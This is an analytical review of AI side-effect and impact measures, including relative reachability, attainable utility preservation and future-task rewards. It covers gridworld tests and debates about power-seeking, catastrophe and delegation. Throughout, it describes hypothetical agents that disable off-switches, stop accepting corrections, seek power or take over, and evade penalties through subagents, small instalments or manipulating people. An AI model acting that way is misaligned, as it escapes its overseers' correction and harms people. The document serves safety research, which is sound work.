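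In deterministic worlds, the formula also creates the same incentives as relative reachability if the baseline runs from the beginning. When the agent shuts the gate, the reward for the storeroom is min(0.59, 0.81) = 0.59, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.22. The two always add up to 0.81, the storeroom's value under the baseline. The agent can't change that value, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising the penalty. The methods still differ in timing, because the 2018 formula applies the full penalty at every step, which gives the agent some incentive to finish quickly.

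Chance events complicate the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over both outcomes doesn't distinguish these cases, so the agent would have to know what the person was about to do. In a simulation, it can find out by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this outside a simulation.

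Krakovna also connected interference with human autonomy. According to a note in the AXRP interview, an agent with a motive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options. The baseline removes this motive without giving any weight to what the person wants. The agent lets the person keep the sandwich because it has nothing to gain by saving it.

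### The open door

In the example of the open front door, the stepwise inaction baseline gives a different result from one that starts at the beginning. Suppose the broken vase carries a penalty of 0.5.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent predicts that the vase will break and receives the full 0.5 penalty when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, because doing nothing would leave the door open. Walking on therefore adds no penalty for the vase, and closing the door does not cancel the earlier penalty. Since closing the door takes an extra step, the agent leaves it open.

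The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left home. In that world the door is shut and the vase is intact, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the damage before the agent has a chance to prevent it. Looking further ahead does not fix this, because the agent has already predicted the damage correctly.

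Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gave a more serious example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car will keep moving unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The stepwise baseline penalises the acceleration because it will lead to a collision. By the time the car reaches the light, however, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to stop.

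These examples changed Krakovna's mind. The 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline because it prevents offsetting, but by 2020 she thought that the task reward should prevent it instead. If the agent earns reward for every moment a rescued vase is intact, it would lose more reward by putting the vase back on the conveyor belt than it would avoid in impact penalties. The impact measure can then use the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

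This puts more work on whoever writes the task reward. An agent that invents a cure for cancer will change many lives, and the reward would have to mark those changes as intended. An agent that builds a power station should still clean up the pollution. The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs, because it describes a world where the agent never acted. Victoria Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, but she told AXRP in 2021 that fixes of this kind still felt ad hoc and that the choice of baseline was an open problem.

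### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested both methods in small gridworlds. In the 2018 paper, they scored agents from 0 for the undesired behavior to 1 for the desired behavior and averaged the results over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with the relative reachability penalty scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because it took the dish off the belt, but close to 1 with either inaction baseline.

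In a second world, called Box, the agent faced the same temptation as in Turner and colleagues' crate test, but a slightly longer route left the box where the agent could still move it. After either route, the agent was on the wrong side of the box and could not return to the starting state. A penalty for losing the starting state therefore scored 0, while relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline.

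Krakovna and colleagues also reran the off-switch test that relative reachability had failed in Turner and colleagues' comparison. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent penalised for both losses and gains did not. This supports Turner and colleagues' explanation of the failure. Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can also make it harder for an agent to produce changes that people want.

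The experimenters chose the penalty weight that scored best on a measure that was hidden from the agent and already counted the side effect. A designer who had such a measure would not need an impact measure. In 2020 the experimenters used a fairer rule, choosing the largest weight that still let the agent earn full reward on its task, or at least 90% of it for the versions that used a neural network.

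The 2020 tests included the sushi restaurant, Box, a new Vase world and Soko-coin. In the new Vase world, the vase stands on the shortest route rather than on a conveyor belt. Soko-coin is a puzzle in which boxes block the way to coins, and an agent can collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so it can never return to the starting state.

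The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect in the other worlds.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
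| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The neural network, which estimated how quickly the agent could reach each goal, handled that puzzle but was less reliable. It still removed about three quarters of the side effects with two boxes and about two thirds with three. The baseline made a difference only in the sushi restaurant, the one world where something happened without the agent.

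The zero for Sushi in the second row is an artifact of the design. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state should have an incentive to keep the sushi on the plate, but in this environment it can't return to that state whatever it does, so the reward never changes.

These early demonstrations used worlds built to isolate one behavior at a time. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, some reviewers of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) initially worried about the gridworlds, simple rewards and reliance on determinism, but they all came to support acceptance. In 2021 Krakovna said that researchers still lacked basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room with vases to walk around. None of the test worlds included a person who had their own tasks and different abilities from the agent's.

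### Whose reach the formula measures

R and V are both maximums over the agent's own policies, starting from the agent's own position, so a reward for keeping future tasks possible may not protect the other people who use the room. Krakovna told AXRP that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward were variations on one idea: "It's all about the agent preserving its future options."

The states an agent can reach are a good proxy for the states people can reach when the agent and the people share surroundings and have similar abilities. A smashed vase is gone for everyone, and a box stuck in a corner is as useless to a person as to the robot if neither can pull it out. The proxy works best for permanent damage to shared things, which most of the gridworld experiments tested.

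The stand-in fails when the agent can do something that a person cannot, as with the trolley that only the robot could push. The penalty may then be small or zero. Suppose a robot and an office worker are both three steps from an archive, and the robot closes a door that only its radio tag can open. If opening the door takes the robot one extra step, its reachability for the archive falls from 0.73 to 0.66, a loss of 0.07. If the door opens automatically as the robot approaches, the loss is zero. The formula doesn't include the worker's reachability, which falls from 0.73 to zero in both cases.

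It also fails for tasks that only a person can do. Suppose an accountant can approve an invoice but the robot cannot, and the robot moves the invoice to a folder the accountant cannot open. If the accountant is inactive in the robot's model of the world, the robot cannot reach an approved invoice either before or after the move, so this goal adds nothing to the penalty. The move itself adds little, since the robot can put the invoice back in one step.

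A better model of the accountant would help in some cases. If the robot predicts that the accountant will approve any invoice in the usual folder, it can reach the approved state by leaving the invoice there and waiting, so the penalty will count the loss. But the penalty would still leave out things the accountant could choose to do but isn't expected to, which are also part of a person's power.

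The opposite error is to treat a reversible side effect as permanent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that one agent may be able to reverse a side effect that another has caused. A robot that cannot refill a printer would count an empty paper tray as a permanent loss, even if anyone in the office could refill it.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues tested the stand-in directly in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*. They built a small kitchen in which one agent prepares food and another uses the kitchen afterwards. One version of the first agent applied the future-task idea without the reference agent, earning extra reward for leaving the kitchen in a state where it could do the next task itself.

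The method worked when both agents had the same abilities. An agent with no extra reward left the fridge open, so the remaining ingredients spoiled and the next agent couldn't make a salad. The agent that considered its own future tasks took one extra step to close the fridge, and the next agent wasn't delayed.

In another test, the second agent had an allergy. The first agent took one step to clean the kitchen, which would have been enough for its own cooking, but the second agent needed it to take two steps and disinfect the room, so the second agent could not cook at all. In a third test, the first agent was tall and put the salt back on the top shelf, so the shorter second agent needed an extra step to get it. A version of the first agent that used the second agent's value function instead of its own avoided both problems, but it had perfect knowledge of that function, which a designer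 would rarely have.

An agent that considers only its own future tasks does not necessarily protect those of people with similar abilities if they start from different places. In another of these tests, six agents wanted to play with the same doll but entered the room at different points. The agent that considered only its own future tasks left the doll beside its entrance.

A designer can change which future tasks matter most. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the probabilities F(i) from human feedback, so that the agent would give more weight to the tasks people care about. With enough weight on the archive, the robot might avoid adding even one step to its own route. But if the door opens automatically for the robot, its loss is zero, so it receives no penalty for leaving the worker locked out, however large the weight.

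## Whether limiting the agent's power protects anyone else

The robot that locks a worker out of the archive shows that a person can lose an ability while the agent keeps its own. Turner accepted this in the 2020 exchange with Krakovna about the revised AUP penalty, writing that impact on a person is a change in that person's attainable utility. People therefore have to stay able to do what they want themselves, even if the agent can still do it for them.

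One of Turner's examples is a land grab. Someone builds a settlement, and a rival seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the builder out. The builder can now do almost nothing with the land, while the rival can do almost anything with it, including leave and let her have it back. An AI agent in the rival's position would still be able to give the builder what she wanted, even though she had lost the land.

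Turner nevertheless thought that limiting the agent's own power could prevent the worst losses to other people. His reasoning depends on a claim about why an AI would cause such losses.

### The argument for limiting only the agent

Turner made that claim in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, an essay from 2020. Combined with Turner's other writing on AUP, it gives an argument in four steps:

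1. Harm to a person is a loss of that person's attainable utility, and a catastrophe destroys the person's ability to get what they want.
2. As long as people keep control over the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high.
3. Realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control only as a way of gaining power for its own goal.
4. A penalty on gaining power removes that incentive.

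If all four hold, the agent will not cause a catastrophe, even though its penalty contains no term for any person.

The two claims about control support Turner's conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking ..." A goal is aligned here if the agent does what people want under every policy that is optimal for that goal and stays optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future. All other goals are unaligned. Making as many paperclips as possible is an unaligned goal, and an agent can make more of them if it controls more steel and nobody can switch it off.

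Turner limited the conjecture to agents in the real world, or in a similarly complex setting with other agents, so a perfect player of tic-tac-toe is not a counterexample. Turner also considered only a single capable AI, leaving out the combined effects of many organisations deploying similar systems. The words "tend to" allow for exceptions. For example, an unaligned goal causes no catastrophe if the agent serves it best by doing nothing, and an agent that valued hurting people for its own sake would cause a catastrophe without needing power as a motive.

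Turner distinguished the concept of AUP from any equation for it. Under the concept, an agent earns reward for its main task minus a scaled penalty for how much its actions change its power. Such an agent might make paperclip production a little more efficient, but it would not build many factories or copy itself. It would monitor only its own abilities, so it would not need a correct inventory of the world, a theory of human values or a way to decide which distant consequences are its responsibility. Turner gave this conceptual version an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if the conjecture is true.

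Turner acknowledged a remaining gap between the concept and a working formula. A loophole in one equation, such as the machine that keeps an agent's measured chances of survival constant, therefore does not refute the idea. An objection to one of the four steps is more serious, because it would apply even to a perfect measure of the agent's power.

### Harm and lost ability

Treating harm as lost ability works well for disasters that ruin things for everyone. In Turner's example, after an asteroid strike, people, AIs and trout can no longer survive, and people and AIs can no longer build red cubes. Turner called this an objective catastrophe, because it destroys the abilities of many different parties at once, and thought that most human catastrophes are of this kind. People who still have energy, time, resources and skill can usually rebuild. Even a trauma that affected only human minds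 would reduce people's power, because it would make them worse at pursuing almost any goal.

Commenters on the essay raised harms that fit its account less well. One pointed out that an AI that wanted people to suffer could do something much worse than an asteroid strike, which at least prevents torture. Turner agreed that some catastrophes are worse than others. Another reader argued that an event such as the Holocaust can weigh heavily against the value of the world, even if people can still improve the future.

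The difficulty is smaller if a measure uses a person's actual goals. An hour of severe pain then lowers attainable utility when it begins, because a future without that pain is no longer possible. But if the measure averages over a wide range of possible goals, most of them may have nothing to do with pain, so the average would barely change. Equating harm with lost ability is therefore more plausible for a person's own attainable utility than for power.

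A third reader pointed out that an agent could avoid objective catastrophes and still have a reason to dethrone humanity. Turner, who was not thinking of directly giving an agent the goal of avoiding such catastrophes, replied that the category was just a useful concept. But the example matters for the penalty, because a takeover raises the agent's attainable utility while lowering everyone else's, whereas an asteroid strike lowers both. A penalty on the agent's gains would apply only to the takeover, while one that also counted its losses would apply to both. Neither penalty would apply to a disaster that left the agent's abilities unchanged.

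### Catastrophes that bring the agent no power

Turner argued from the conjecture that if catastrophe implies power-seeking, then no power-seeking implies no catastrophe. Another commenter showed that the published wording doesn't support this inference. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Removing one cause prevents a bad result only if no other cause would produce it. The commenter proposed a stronger wording, in which any catastrophic optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic because of power-seeking. The argument for AUP depends on something close to this version.

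Krakovna's case of the escaped virus is an objection to the stronger version. The laboratory AI earns its reward by designing viruses, and a pandemic need not make it better at that. Krakovna chose the example because the disasters people already worry about, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, can happen without anyone taking over the world. She thinks the world is fragile enough that a very capable AI could set off one of them fairly easily without first gaining control.

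A virus could escape even if the AI pursues its goal optimally. Suppose careful containment takes time the AI could spend designing viruses, and an outbreak would not interrupt its work. Then the best policy for its goal is to be less careful about containment. The goal is unaligned and the policy is catastrophic, but the AI gains nothing it could use for anything else.

Penalising losses as well as gains might help a little. If the AI depended on human technicians and suppliers, a pandemic would reduce what it could do, and an AUP penalty that counted both would be above zero. But its size would depend on how much the AI needed those people, so in a fully automated laboratory the penalty could be close to zero however many people died. Turner's revised penalty, which uses the AI's own reward and ignores losses, would be zero in either case.

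Turner had already allowed for exceptions of this sort, giving the example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The conjecture was that when catastrophic policies are optimal, the reason is usually power. Turner put power-seeking first because designers who cannot prevent it alone cannot prevent it and smaller side effects together.

Turner also expected that if an agent had gained no power over people, they could switch it off when they disliked what it was starting to do. This is a good reply for harms that develop slowly and visibly, but a much weaker one for the virus, because shutting down the laboratory does not retrieve a virus that has already left it.

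Evidence about existing systems doesn't settle how common the exceptions are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that optimising a misspecified objective often gives undesirable but not necessarily catastrophic results, and that most examples in earlier literature are benign. Those examples are evidence against any simple claim that a wrong objective leads to disaster, but they are weaker evidence against Turner's conjecture, because it concerns the best possible policies in a complex world and few of the systems in that literature came close to finding those.

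An agent can also fail people by doing too little. Turner described a goal best served by inaction as harmless, but a reader imagined giving that goal to a system that protects the Earth from asteroids. If the system stopped working at the critical time, the result could be catastrophic, yet a penalty that compares each act with doing nothing would never apply. Turner also conceded that an agent would need a great deal of power to protect people from someone else's dangerous superintelligence, and that AUP restrains well-meaning and bad agents alike.

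### From the agent's goal to the person's goal

Shah reasoned that because impact on any party is a change in that party's attainable utility, an AI that is supposed to avoid catastrophe for a human should be penalized for changing the human's attainable utility. But the revised AUP penalty regulates how well the AI can pursue its own goal, which differs from the human's, or there would be no problem to solve. Shah asked why this should keep the human able to pursue the human's goal.

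Shah then suggested the best available answer, that both abilities depend on how much power the AI has. If the AI has little power, others can pursue their goals about as well as if the AI did not exist. So if limiting the AI's ability to pursue its own goal keeps its power low, it also protects the human. Shah did not find this convincing unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

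This answer makes two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. The first is that an agent's ability to pursue its own goal is a good guide to its power. A mail-sorting robot that acquired a master key to the building would have much more power, but it might not sort mail any faster. The second is that an agent with little power leaves other people about as capable as they would be without it. If the robot parks a trolley in a doorway, it has no more power than before, but its colleague can no longer get through. Turner's claim was about huge losses, so a blocked doorway doesn't refute it. The escaped virus is a better test, because the loss is huge and the AI's power stays the same.

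Turner's defence of AUP in SafeLife relied on people acting only through the agent, so that the agent's options were also theirs. It did not use the conjecture, and the levels contained no other agents for the AI to gain power over.

Krakovna objected that if she cared only about the green patterns and the agent destroyed them all, it would be "cold comfort" that it had not sought power. She might have no way to make new ones, and she would have lost her ability to get what she wanted. Turner said it was a great question where the boundary lies between settings like this and settings where people act for themselves.

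Where that boundary lies affects which penalty to use. If people act only through the agent, the penalty should count the agent's losses, because each one is also a loss to them. If people act for themselves, Turner's argument requires only a penalty on the agent's gains. In many workplaces, people do both. A warehouse worker may depend on a robot to fetch things from the top shelves but walk to the loading bay without help. If the robot loses the use of its arm, the worker can no longer get things from the top shelves, and a penalty on gains alone doesn't count this. If the robot blocks the way to the loading bay but can easily get past the obstacle itself, a penalty on its losses doesn't count that either.

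### Doing more without becoming able to do more

Even if an agent's power were the right thing to limit, the agent would still have to do its job. Turner summarised conceptual AUP as optimising the objective without becoming more able to optimise the objective. Shah doubted that this meant anything. Optimising an objective over time includes acting now so that it can increase more later, which is also what becoming more able to optimise it means. Only acts that earn reward immediately do the first without the second. Fetching a ladder to change a light bulb doesn't qualify, because it only puts someone in a position to produce light. Shah's nearest interpretation of the phrase was an instruction to be short-sighted, which would make the AI useless.

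Turner replied to this with the example of a factory manager whom the owner has told to make plenty of paperclips without increasing production capacity. The manager can obey without being short-sighted, because a good manager can foresee breakdowns and prevent them without raising capacity above its starting level.

Turner then compared three plans:

- The manager makes ten paperclips a day.
- The manager makes ten paperclips a day, but also takes over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could make millions a day and never does.
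- The manager takes over the planet and makes millions of paperclips a day.

The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips and differ only in what the manager could do, yet it is easy to see which one the owner would forbid. This is good evidence that the idea is more than short-sightedness. It also suggests a way to deal with the ladder, since someone who could have fetched it all along has not exceeded their original abilities.

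Shah objected that the instruction is clear only because it names the forbidden changes. His objection also covered buying another factory and spreading propaganda that leads other people to hand over paperclips. Shah also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. This case is hard for Turner because medical research largely consists of gaining abilities that nobody had at the start. Turner called these good questions but did not answer them in that exchange.

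The penalty discourages the manager from making employees work longer hours only if that counts as an increase under the chosen definition of the factory's capacity. Any protection the employees get is accidental, because the penalty does not measure their ability to do other things with their evenings.

### Whether one party's gain is another's loss

Turner's argument would be much stronger if power were a fixed quantity, so that nobody could lose any without somebody else gaining it. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* gives an intuitive case for competition over power. Two agents, Ogre and Giant, are each rewarded for their own power. Most goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant will try to keep those for itself, so Ogre can gain by dethroning Giant. In an earlier piece that Turner quotes, the researcher Jessica Taylor wrote about the percentage of the world's power that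 humans control. Percentages add up to 100, so when one party's share grows, the share left for others shrinks, even if everyone is becoming more capable.

This picture combines two claims. The first is that when an agent gains power, other people lose it. If that is false, a penalty on power will sometimes block gains that hurt nobody. The second is that when people lose a great deal of power, the agent must have gained some. The penalty will miss some of the losses it is supposed to prevent if this claim is false. Turner's argument for protecting people depends on the second claim, at least for catastrophes, and the virus is a counterexample to it. Philosophers writing about AI and power have mostly examined the first claim.

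In a 2021 paper, Turner, Shah and others proved that, for most reward functions, optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that they offered no extended argument for this conjecture. They define power mathematically as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want that ability in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

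Thorstad also considers whether keeping options open would require an agent to take resources from people, partly to stop them from using those resources to close off its options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people may itself close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent's gains may still harm people, but these arguments show that the harm depends on what the agent wants and does not follow from the gains alone.

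Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which power is not scarce. A group of friends is ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence which outcomes occur, and absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

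Tarsney thinks this changes when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. One agent can then get the outcome it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. This makes power at least partly rivalrous, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent seek to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the question of exactly when this happens to later work.

Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, proved a result for the most competitive case, constant-sum games. In these games, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so whatever one player wins, the others lose. Stavrianos defined a player's power as the highest reward the player could expect, given how the others are playing, averaged over the goals the player might have. The players' powers always add up to at least the fixed total, and they equal it only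 at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

A coin game shows why the sum can be larger. Two players each choose heads or tails. Anna gets 1 point if the choices match, and Ben gets 1 point if they differ. Suppose both always choose heads. Anna can win by still choosing heads, and Ben could win by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1 and the sum is 2, although there is only one point to win. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.5 points, and the sum is 1. Stavrianos concluded that power becomes scarcer as players improve, because they stop making mistakes that others could exploit.

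At the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspected that in such games every player can have as much power as in their best case. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), treats the two extremes as limiting cases and hypothesises that power gets scarcer as players' goals become less aligned, but it does not establish the general relationship.

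The coin game also shows that one player can lose power without the other gaining any, even in direct competition. If both players again start by always choosing heads, and only Anna switches to choosing at random, Ben's power falls from 1 to 0.5 because he can no longer predict her. Anna's power stays at 1 because Ben still always chooses heads, so she could match him every time. Her power depends on the best she could do against Ben, not on what she actually does. Similarly, in Tarsney's pizza example, if one friend stopped deferring and insisted on anchovies, the others would lose their power over the pizza, but that friend would have no more power than before.

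AUP has the same property. An agent's attainable utility is the highest value any of its policies could achieve, so the agent can change its behavior in a way that reduces what everyone around it can do without changing that value. An office assistant that stops accepting corrections from staff can still book every room it could book before, so the penalty for changes in its room-booking ability is zero.

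Turner's inference works best in a constant-sum game with two expert players. At equilibrium their powers add up to a fixed total, so if the AI's power does not rise, the human's cannot fall. This may not hold with a third player. Suppose an AI assistant, a manager and the rest of the team have powers of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 at one equilibrium, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 at another. Both total 1 and the assistant's power is the same, but the rest of the team has lost three quarters of its power to the manager.

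## Power that passes to an operator, a successor or another system

An AUP penalty on the scheduling assistant would measure neither the manager's gain nor the team's loss, because it uses only the assistant's own Q-values.

### Whose future actions a Q-value covers

For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, Turner and colleagues use the standard rule:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

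The agent takes action a, collects the reward Rᵢ assigns to it and arrives in a new state s′. There it takes the best available action, a′, and it does the same at every later step. Each maximum runs over the agent's own actions. Other people's actions help determine s′, as wind and conveyor belts do, but they don't appear in the formula as choices. Turner and colleagues describe humans as "implicitly present in the environment".

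Another person's ability therefore affects the agent's Q-value for goal i only through what the agent expects that person to do with it. The ability matters if the agent could get the person to use it for goal i, or if the person's likely behavior would help or hinder that goal.

Suppose an office robot cannot enter an archive, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 when a certain file comes out. The robot has a single chance to add its operator to the archive's access list, after which it can ask for the file at the next step. With probability p the operator brings the file out one step later, and otherwise refuses for good. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value is 0.81p for adding the operator and zero for doing nothing. The difference, which determines the penalty, is 0.81 for an operator who always does what the robot asks, 0.08 for one who agrees a tenth of the time, and zero for one who ignores the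 robot. The operator gains the same access in all three cases, but the penalty is smallest where the robot has the least influence over how the operator uses that access.

Even the gain from adding an obliging operator almost disappears if the access list stays open. After doing nothing for one step, the robot can still add the operator at the next, so doing nothing has a Q-value of 0.73p, at most 0.08 less than adding the operator immediately. Planning several steps ahead, which solved the off-switch test, doesn't help because the list is still open when the plan ends. The robot's attainable utility already includes whatever it could obtain by granting access, so granting it changes little.

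Relative reachability has the same limitation, because it also takes its maximum over the agent's own policies. It also ignores gains in reachability, so it would not penalize adding an operator, however willing that operator was to help the agent.

### Three kinds of recipient

An assistant can give its operator a great deal of power through advice, such as how to outbid a rival firm, without changing its own abilities. The assistant's Q-values may change a little if it expects the operator to act on the advice, but they don't measure what the operator can now do to the rival.

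When an agent gives up resources it could have used, AUP penalises the loss of abilities. If an assistant transfers its computing budget to the operator, for example, the size of the penalty depends on what the assistant could have done with the budget, which may have little relation to what the operator can do with it. Turner's revised penalty would be zero, because it counts only gains in the agent's ability to do its own task.

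In a 2021 interview on AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Turner why a measure should track the robot's losses when a broken vase matters to its owner. Turner said that this was convenient, and also that a person's prospects can fall only so far if the person can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing. This second reason assumes that the robot's ability is a fair measure of the person's. Turner admitted that it isn't always, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

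Turner's argument sets a lower limit on the operator's abilities but no upper limit. It also offers little to a bystander, who cannot redirect the robot. Turner agreed with Filan that AUP is most useful when people can already correct the agent. In an office, those people are usually the ones who stand to gain from its work.

The operator may also control the penalty weight λ. Turner told AXRP that companies would face competitive pressure to let their systems have a little more impact, and he expected some to go too far. An operator who wanted a transfer of power would have a similar reason to lower λ, even if the formula counted the transfer as impact.

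Another company's system can gain power in much the same way. Suppose a purchasing agent gives a supplier's AI system a live view of its employer's stock. If the supplier's system accepts requests from the agent, some of what that system can now do counts towards the agent's attainable utility. If it works only for the supplier, its new knowledge may add nothing to that utility. AUP would count a loss if the agent expected the supplier's system to reserve delivery slots that the agent needed. But if the supplier used the stock figures to charge the employer more, the penalty would reflect this only if an auxiliary reward depended on money.

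The third recipient is a subagent, which may also be the agent's successor if it takes over the agent's work. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong concluded that, under the inaction baseline, delegation can largely undo a limit on gaining power but not a limit on losing it. Delegation therefore weakens AUP more than relative reachability, which penalises only losses. This is a serious problem for Turner's argument about catastrophe, which depends on the limit on gains.

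### Telling a subagent from a person

To close this gap by counting the subagent's abilities too, a designer would need a way to identify subagents, and the formula doesn't provide one. A subagent, a colleague and a supplier's system all enter it in the same way, as things that help to determine the next state. The designer would therefore have to penalise increases in every other party's abilities to be sure of including every subagent.

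Suppose a warehouse trainee is studying for a forklift licence. If the penalty compares her abilities with what they would be if the agent did nothing, the agent has a reason not to lend her the manual. If the designer drops that comparison and penalises the agent for her ability to drive a forklift, however she acquired it, the agent has a reason to hide the manual.

One reader of Armstrong's analysis attributed the loophole to this missing distinction and suggested that designers would have to model responsibility. The reader gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase while walking around. Whether the parents are to blame depends on the boy's age and many other things, and people judge such cases using complex rules about accountability. The reader expected that a robust measure for a complicated environment would have to include some of those rules.

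Turner thought responsibility was a distraction and replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. That is weak evidence on this point, because SafeLife, the most complex of the early AUP tests, had no subagents or people acting for themselves. A measure could therefore work there without distinguishing who was responsible for an effect.

Turner accepted that the subagent problem remained open. Design changes had resolved several earlier objections to AUP, and Turner expected that they would probably resolve this one too. But Turner conceded that none of the improvements so far had solved it, which was some evidence that it was harder than the others.

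In the 2018 post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner tried to work out which effects an agent is responsible for. An agent penalized for every side effect, whoever causes it, has a reason to control everyone to prevent side effects. Turner's solution was an early version of the stepwise baseline, in which people can respond differently depending on whether the agent continues with its plan or stops. If the agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it, the method is meant to attribute the breakage to the person.

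This removes the motive to control people, but it lets an agent that can manipulate people avoid the penalty by having them cause the damage. Turner could not find a value-free way to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action merely leads someone to decide to break it. By the end of the post, Turner was more doubtful that any concise solution could avoid difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

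A commenter on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* wasn't sure the choice was so stark, because immobilising people is itself a large effect. A penalty that included people's reactions might therefore simply teach the agent not to influence them unduly. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

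A transfer of power raises this difficulty before anyone has caused damage. The operator on the archive's access list may never open a file. If the robot is responsible for everything the operator could do there, it can hardly give anyone access, but without any such responsibility it can give anyone access to everything. People usually settle such cases by asking who is entitled to the access and what they are likely to do with it, and AUP represents neither.

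Filan suggested to Turner on AXRP that a measure could separate agents whose choices deserve respect from the rest of the environment, so that it would treat a person's decision differently from a gust of wind. Turner could imagine this working for practical purposes, but expected a general version to be messy and vulnerable in edge cases. A subagent is an obvious edge case, because it makes choices as a person does. A company could identify many subagents by keeping a register of every program its agent starts. The register would not include the supplier's system, which the agent did not create, or a person the agent had persuaded to act for it.

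Turner had also considered leaving more of the judgement to people. In one scheme from 2018, the baseline of "doing nothing" meant asking the engineers to inspect the plan and then waiting for a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, so an agent that went ahead anyway would have far more power than under the baseline. By 2021 Turner had become more pessimistic about using AUP on very capable systems and hadn't thought about such schemes for some time.

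### Safety objectives in strict order

Nayebi makes human approval the first priority and a form of AUP a lower one. The proposal builds on five criteria for a correctable AI that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. One criterion requires any system the AI creates to also accept shutdown. The one-round result omits this criterion, so Nayebi extends the game to many rounds and adds an action that creates a subagent. In each round, the assistant can shut itself down, act without asking, or propose an action and wait for the human to approve it or press the off-switch.

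Keeping the terms in strict order requires large gaps between their weights. If the task's value lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest side-effect penalty that counts is 0.1, the side-effect term needs more than 20 times the weight of the task term. Very small penalties would require enormous weights, so Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to a fixed step or ignoring those below a threshold. With a threshold, an assistant could transfer power in many small instalments without penalty, because the stepwise baseline already includes the earlier instalments.

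The extension assumes that a new subagent inherits all five terms and their weights, because Nayebi builds this into the definition of the action that creates it. This avoids the problem of recognising subagents, at least for those the agent creates through that action. The assumption doesn't cover another company's system, which may have different objectives, or a subagent whose values an attacker has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, although checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

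The many-round guarantee depends on other strong assumptions. The number of rounds is finite, the task's value has a known limit, and there are limits on the errors in the learned objective and in the assistant's planning. One further condition restricts the theorem to extremely short-sighted agents. It requires three safety margins, which Nayebi calculates from the gaps between the weights, to exceed the following threshold:

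e = 2Wγ / (1 − γ)

Here W is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task value. All three margins can exceed e only if the weight on deference is more than 2e and the other three safety weights are each more than e. W must then be more than 5e, which requires γ to be below 1/11, or about 0.09, so a reward one step away would be worth less than a tenth of an immediate one. The agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds used a γ of 0.996.

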